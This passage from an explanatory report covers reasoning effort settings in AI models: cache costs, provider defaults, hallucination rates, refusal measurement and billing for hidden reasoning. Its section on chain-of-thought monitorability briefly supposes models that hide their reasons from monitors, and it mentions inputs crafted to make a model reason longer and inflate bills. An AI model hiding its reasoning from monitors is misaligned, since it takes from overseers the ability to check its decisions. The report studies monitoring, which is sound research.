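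In a long agent session, this can cost more than the lower effort saves. Reading a history of 200,000 tokens from Fable 5.2's cache costs $0.04, while processing it again costs at least $1.60. The $1.56 difference would pay for 39,000 output tokens, so lowering the effort saves money only if it shortens later replies by more than that in total.

With newer Claude models on some platforms, the caller can avoid this by inserting the new level as a message in the conversation, which leaves the earlier text unchanged and preserves the cache. Adding an instruction such as "Answer directly without deliberating" also preserves the cache, but not every model follows it. Fable 5.1 usually does, but Haiku 5.5 is unreliable, and Fable 5.2 is equally unreliable at medium effort and above.

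### When the caller chooses nothing

Many requests don't specify an effort level, so they run at the provider's default. The default is high on Claude Opus 5 and medium on Opus 5.5, so the same request drops from high to medium after an upgrade. It returns to high if the caller then moves to Fable 5.2. Neither change produces an error message, and the caller can notice it only in the cost, the delay and the results.

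Moon checked what several models did in July 2026 when a request left out the depth setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models used medium effort, and their responses included that level. Claude Fable 5 defaulted to high effort and always had thinking available. Claude Opus 4.8 also defaulted to high effort, but according to its documentation it didn't think unless the caller turned thinking on. Moon couldn't confirm this from the response, because a missing thinking block can also mean thinking was on but the model didn't use it.

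Anthropic's experience with Claude Code in spring 2026 suggests how much a default matters. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with high effort as the default. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, the model at medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default on March 4. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to find, but most users stayed at medium. On April 7, Anthropic restored the higher default.

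Two other faults make it hard to tell how much harm the lower default did. A bug introduced on March 26 repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made it forgetful. The limit on response length followed in April. Neither fault can explain complaints from before March 26, but Anthropic found those hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problem at first.

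There is better evidence that most people keep the default even when they can change it, which leaves the provider to decide how much reasoning they get. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Pro plan users couldn't change the default at all in Claude's desktop version or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

### Guessing, following instructions and refusing

More reasoning could make a model less likely to guess, by giving it time to notice that it doesn't know. It could also make the model more likely to guess, by helping it construct a plausible answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this behavior with factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is

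incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, so it can be high even for a model that rarely makes mistakes. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. With an accuracy of A percent and a net score of N, the hallucination rate is (A − N) / (100 − A). Fable 5.1 at max effort had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, which gives 24 / 33, or about 73%.

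Scores look similar at neighboring effort levels near the top of the scale. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high and 43 at xhigh, and Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 66% at xhigh and 67% at max. These figures don't show whether effort affects guessing, even between those levels. If accuracy rose from 60% to 62% while the net score fell from 44 to 43, the hallucination rate would rise from 40% to 50%. The figures also don't cover low effort. The model clearly matters, since the hallucination rate at max effort was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for Astra.

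Anthropic offers advice on which effort level to use for following instructions, but no measurements by level. It recommends high effort on Haiku 5.5 for strict instruction following. For Claude Opus 4.7, it suggests adding a checklist for multi-part tasks at low effort, and warns that max effort can lead to overthinking on some tasks that require a fixed output format. If this advice is right, the best level depends on the model and the kind of instruction.

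Anthropic's advice on effort also includes no refusal rates for harmful requests. To measure them, researchers would have to run the same harmful and harmless requests repeatedly at every effort level and record which model answered. Separate safety classifiers can decline a request to Fable, and the caller can have another model answer it instead. In Artificial Analysis' tests of Fable 5.1, these substitute models wrote about 4% of the output tokens. Without the record, researchers could mistake a decision by a classifier or a substitute for an effect of effort.

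### Can a monitor follow the reasoning?

Effort also determines how much of a model's reasoning text people or software can monitor. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) distinguish legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, from coverage, which is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. They had a language model rate both, checked that the ratings changed when they deliberately damaged the reasoning, and found high scores for several frontier models on difficult benchmarks.

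Lower effort seems more likely to reduce a chain of thought's coverage than its legibility, because a short chain can be clear and still omit a step. When the model skips thinking altogether, a monitor has only the answer and any tool calls. That may be enough for a simple question, which a person could answer without help, but not for a decision with a hidden motive.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results partly fit this picture, since heavy compression hid the influence of medical cues but not of the user's political views. The models were small and trained to reason briefly, so the result may not carry over to the effort levels of frontier models. Researchers could test this by applying Emmons and colleagues' ratings to the same tasks at every effort level. They would also need to test models that try to hide their reasons, because the ratings measure only how readable the reasoning is by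 default.

### Paying for reasoning that nobody can check

Customers usually can't do this kind of monitoring themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what providers let customers see, lists summaries and a token count for OpenAI's reasoning models, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models return no thinking text by default. Customers can request a summary, but Anthropic charges for the full hidden reasoning either way. In Anthropic's sample usage record, 312 of 348 output tokens are thinking.

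The customer can count the other 36 tokens but has to trust the provider's count of the 312. The delay offers a rough check. At 50 tokens per second, a 200-second wait corresponds to about 10,000 tokens, so a charge for 100,000 would be suspicious. But speed varies with server load, and the check can't detect a modest overcharge. Even a correct count doesn't show that the reasoning was useful, which is why Sun and colleagues call effort a credence good. Inputs crafted to make a model reason longer can also raise the bill.

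Comparing settings from the outside is also difficult, and 300 calls weren't enough to tell whether two of them were the same. Moon ran Sonnet 5 on the AIME problems with high effort selected and with no level selected, which Anthropic documents as exactly equivalent. The average call cost 8.0 cents with high selected and 7.0 cents with no level selected, and the 95% interval for the gap, 0.2 to 2.0 cents, excludes zero. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because there were only 30 problems, the request with high selected always went first, and one 39-cent call accounts for about a quarter of the gap. Moon doesn't claim that selecting the level caused the gap.

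Sun and colleagues want providers to make reasoning charges verifiable and to specify what each level controls, including tokens, the length of agent runs and behavior. Providers could publish the typical and 95th-percentile number of thinking tokens at each level for every model version, measured on a public set of tasks. They could also label each response with the level and model that produced it. An outside auditor could compare a random sample of bills with the hidden reasoning, without giving customers access to it.

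Reports of benchmark scores should also state the effort level and whether customers can buy it. In its September launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI raised the reported score of the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the higher score came from a reasoning level that wasn't commercially available for Sol.
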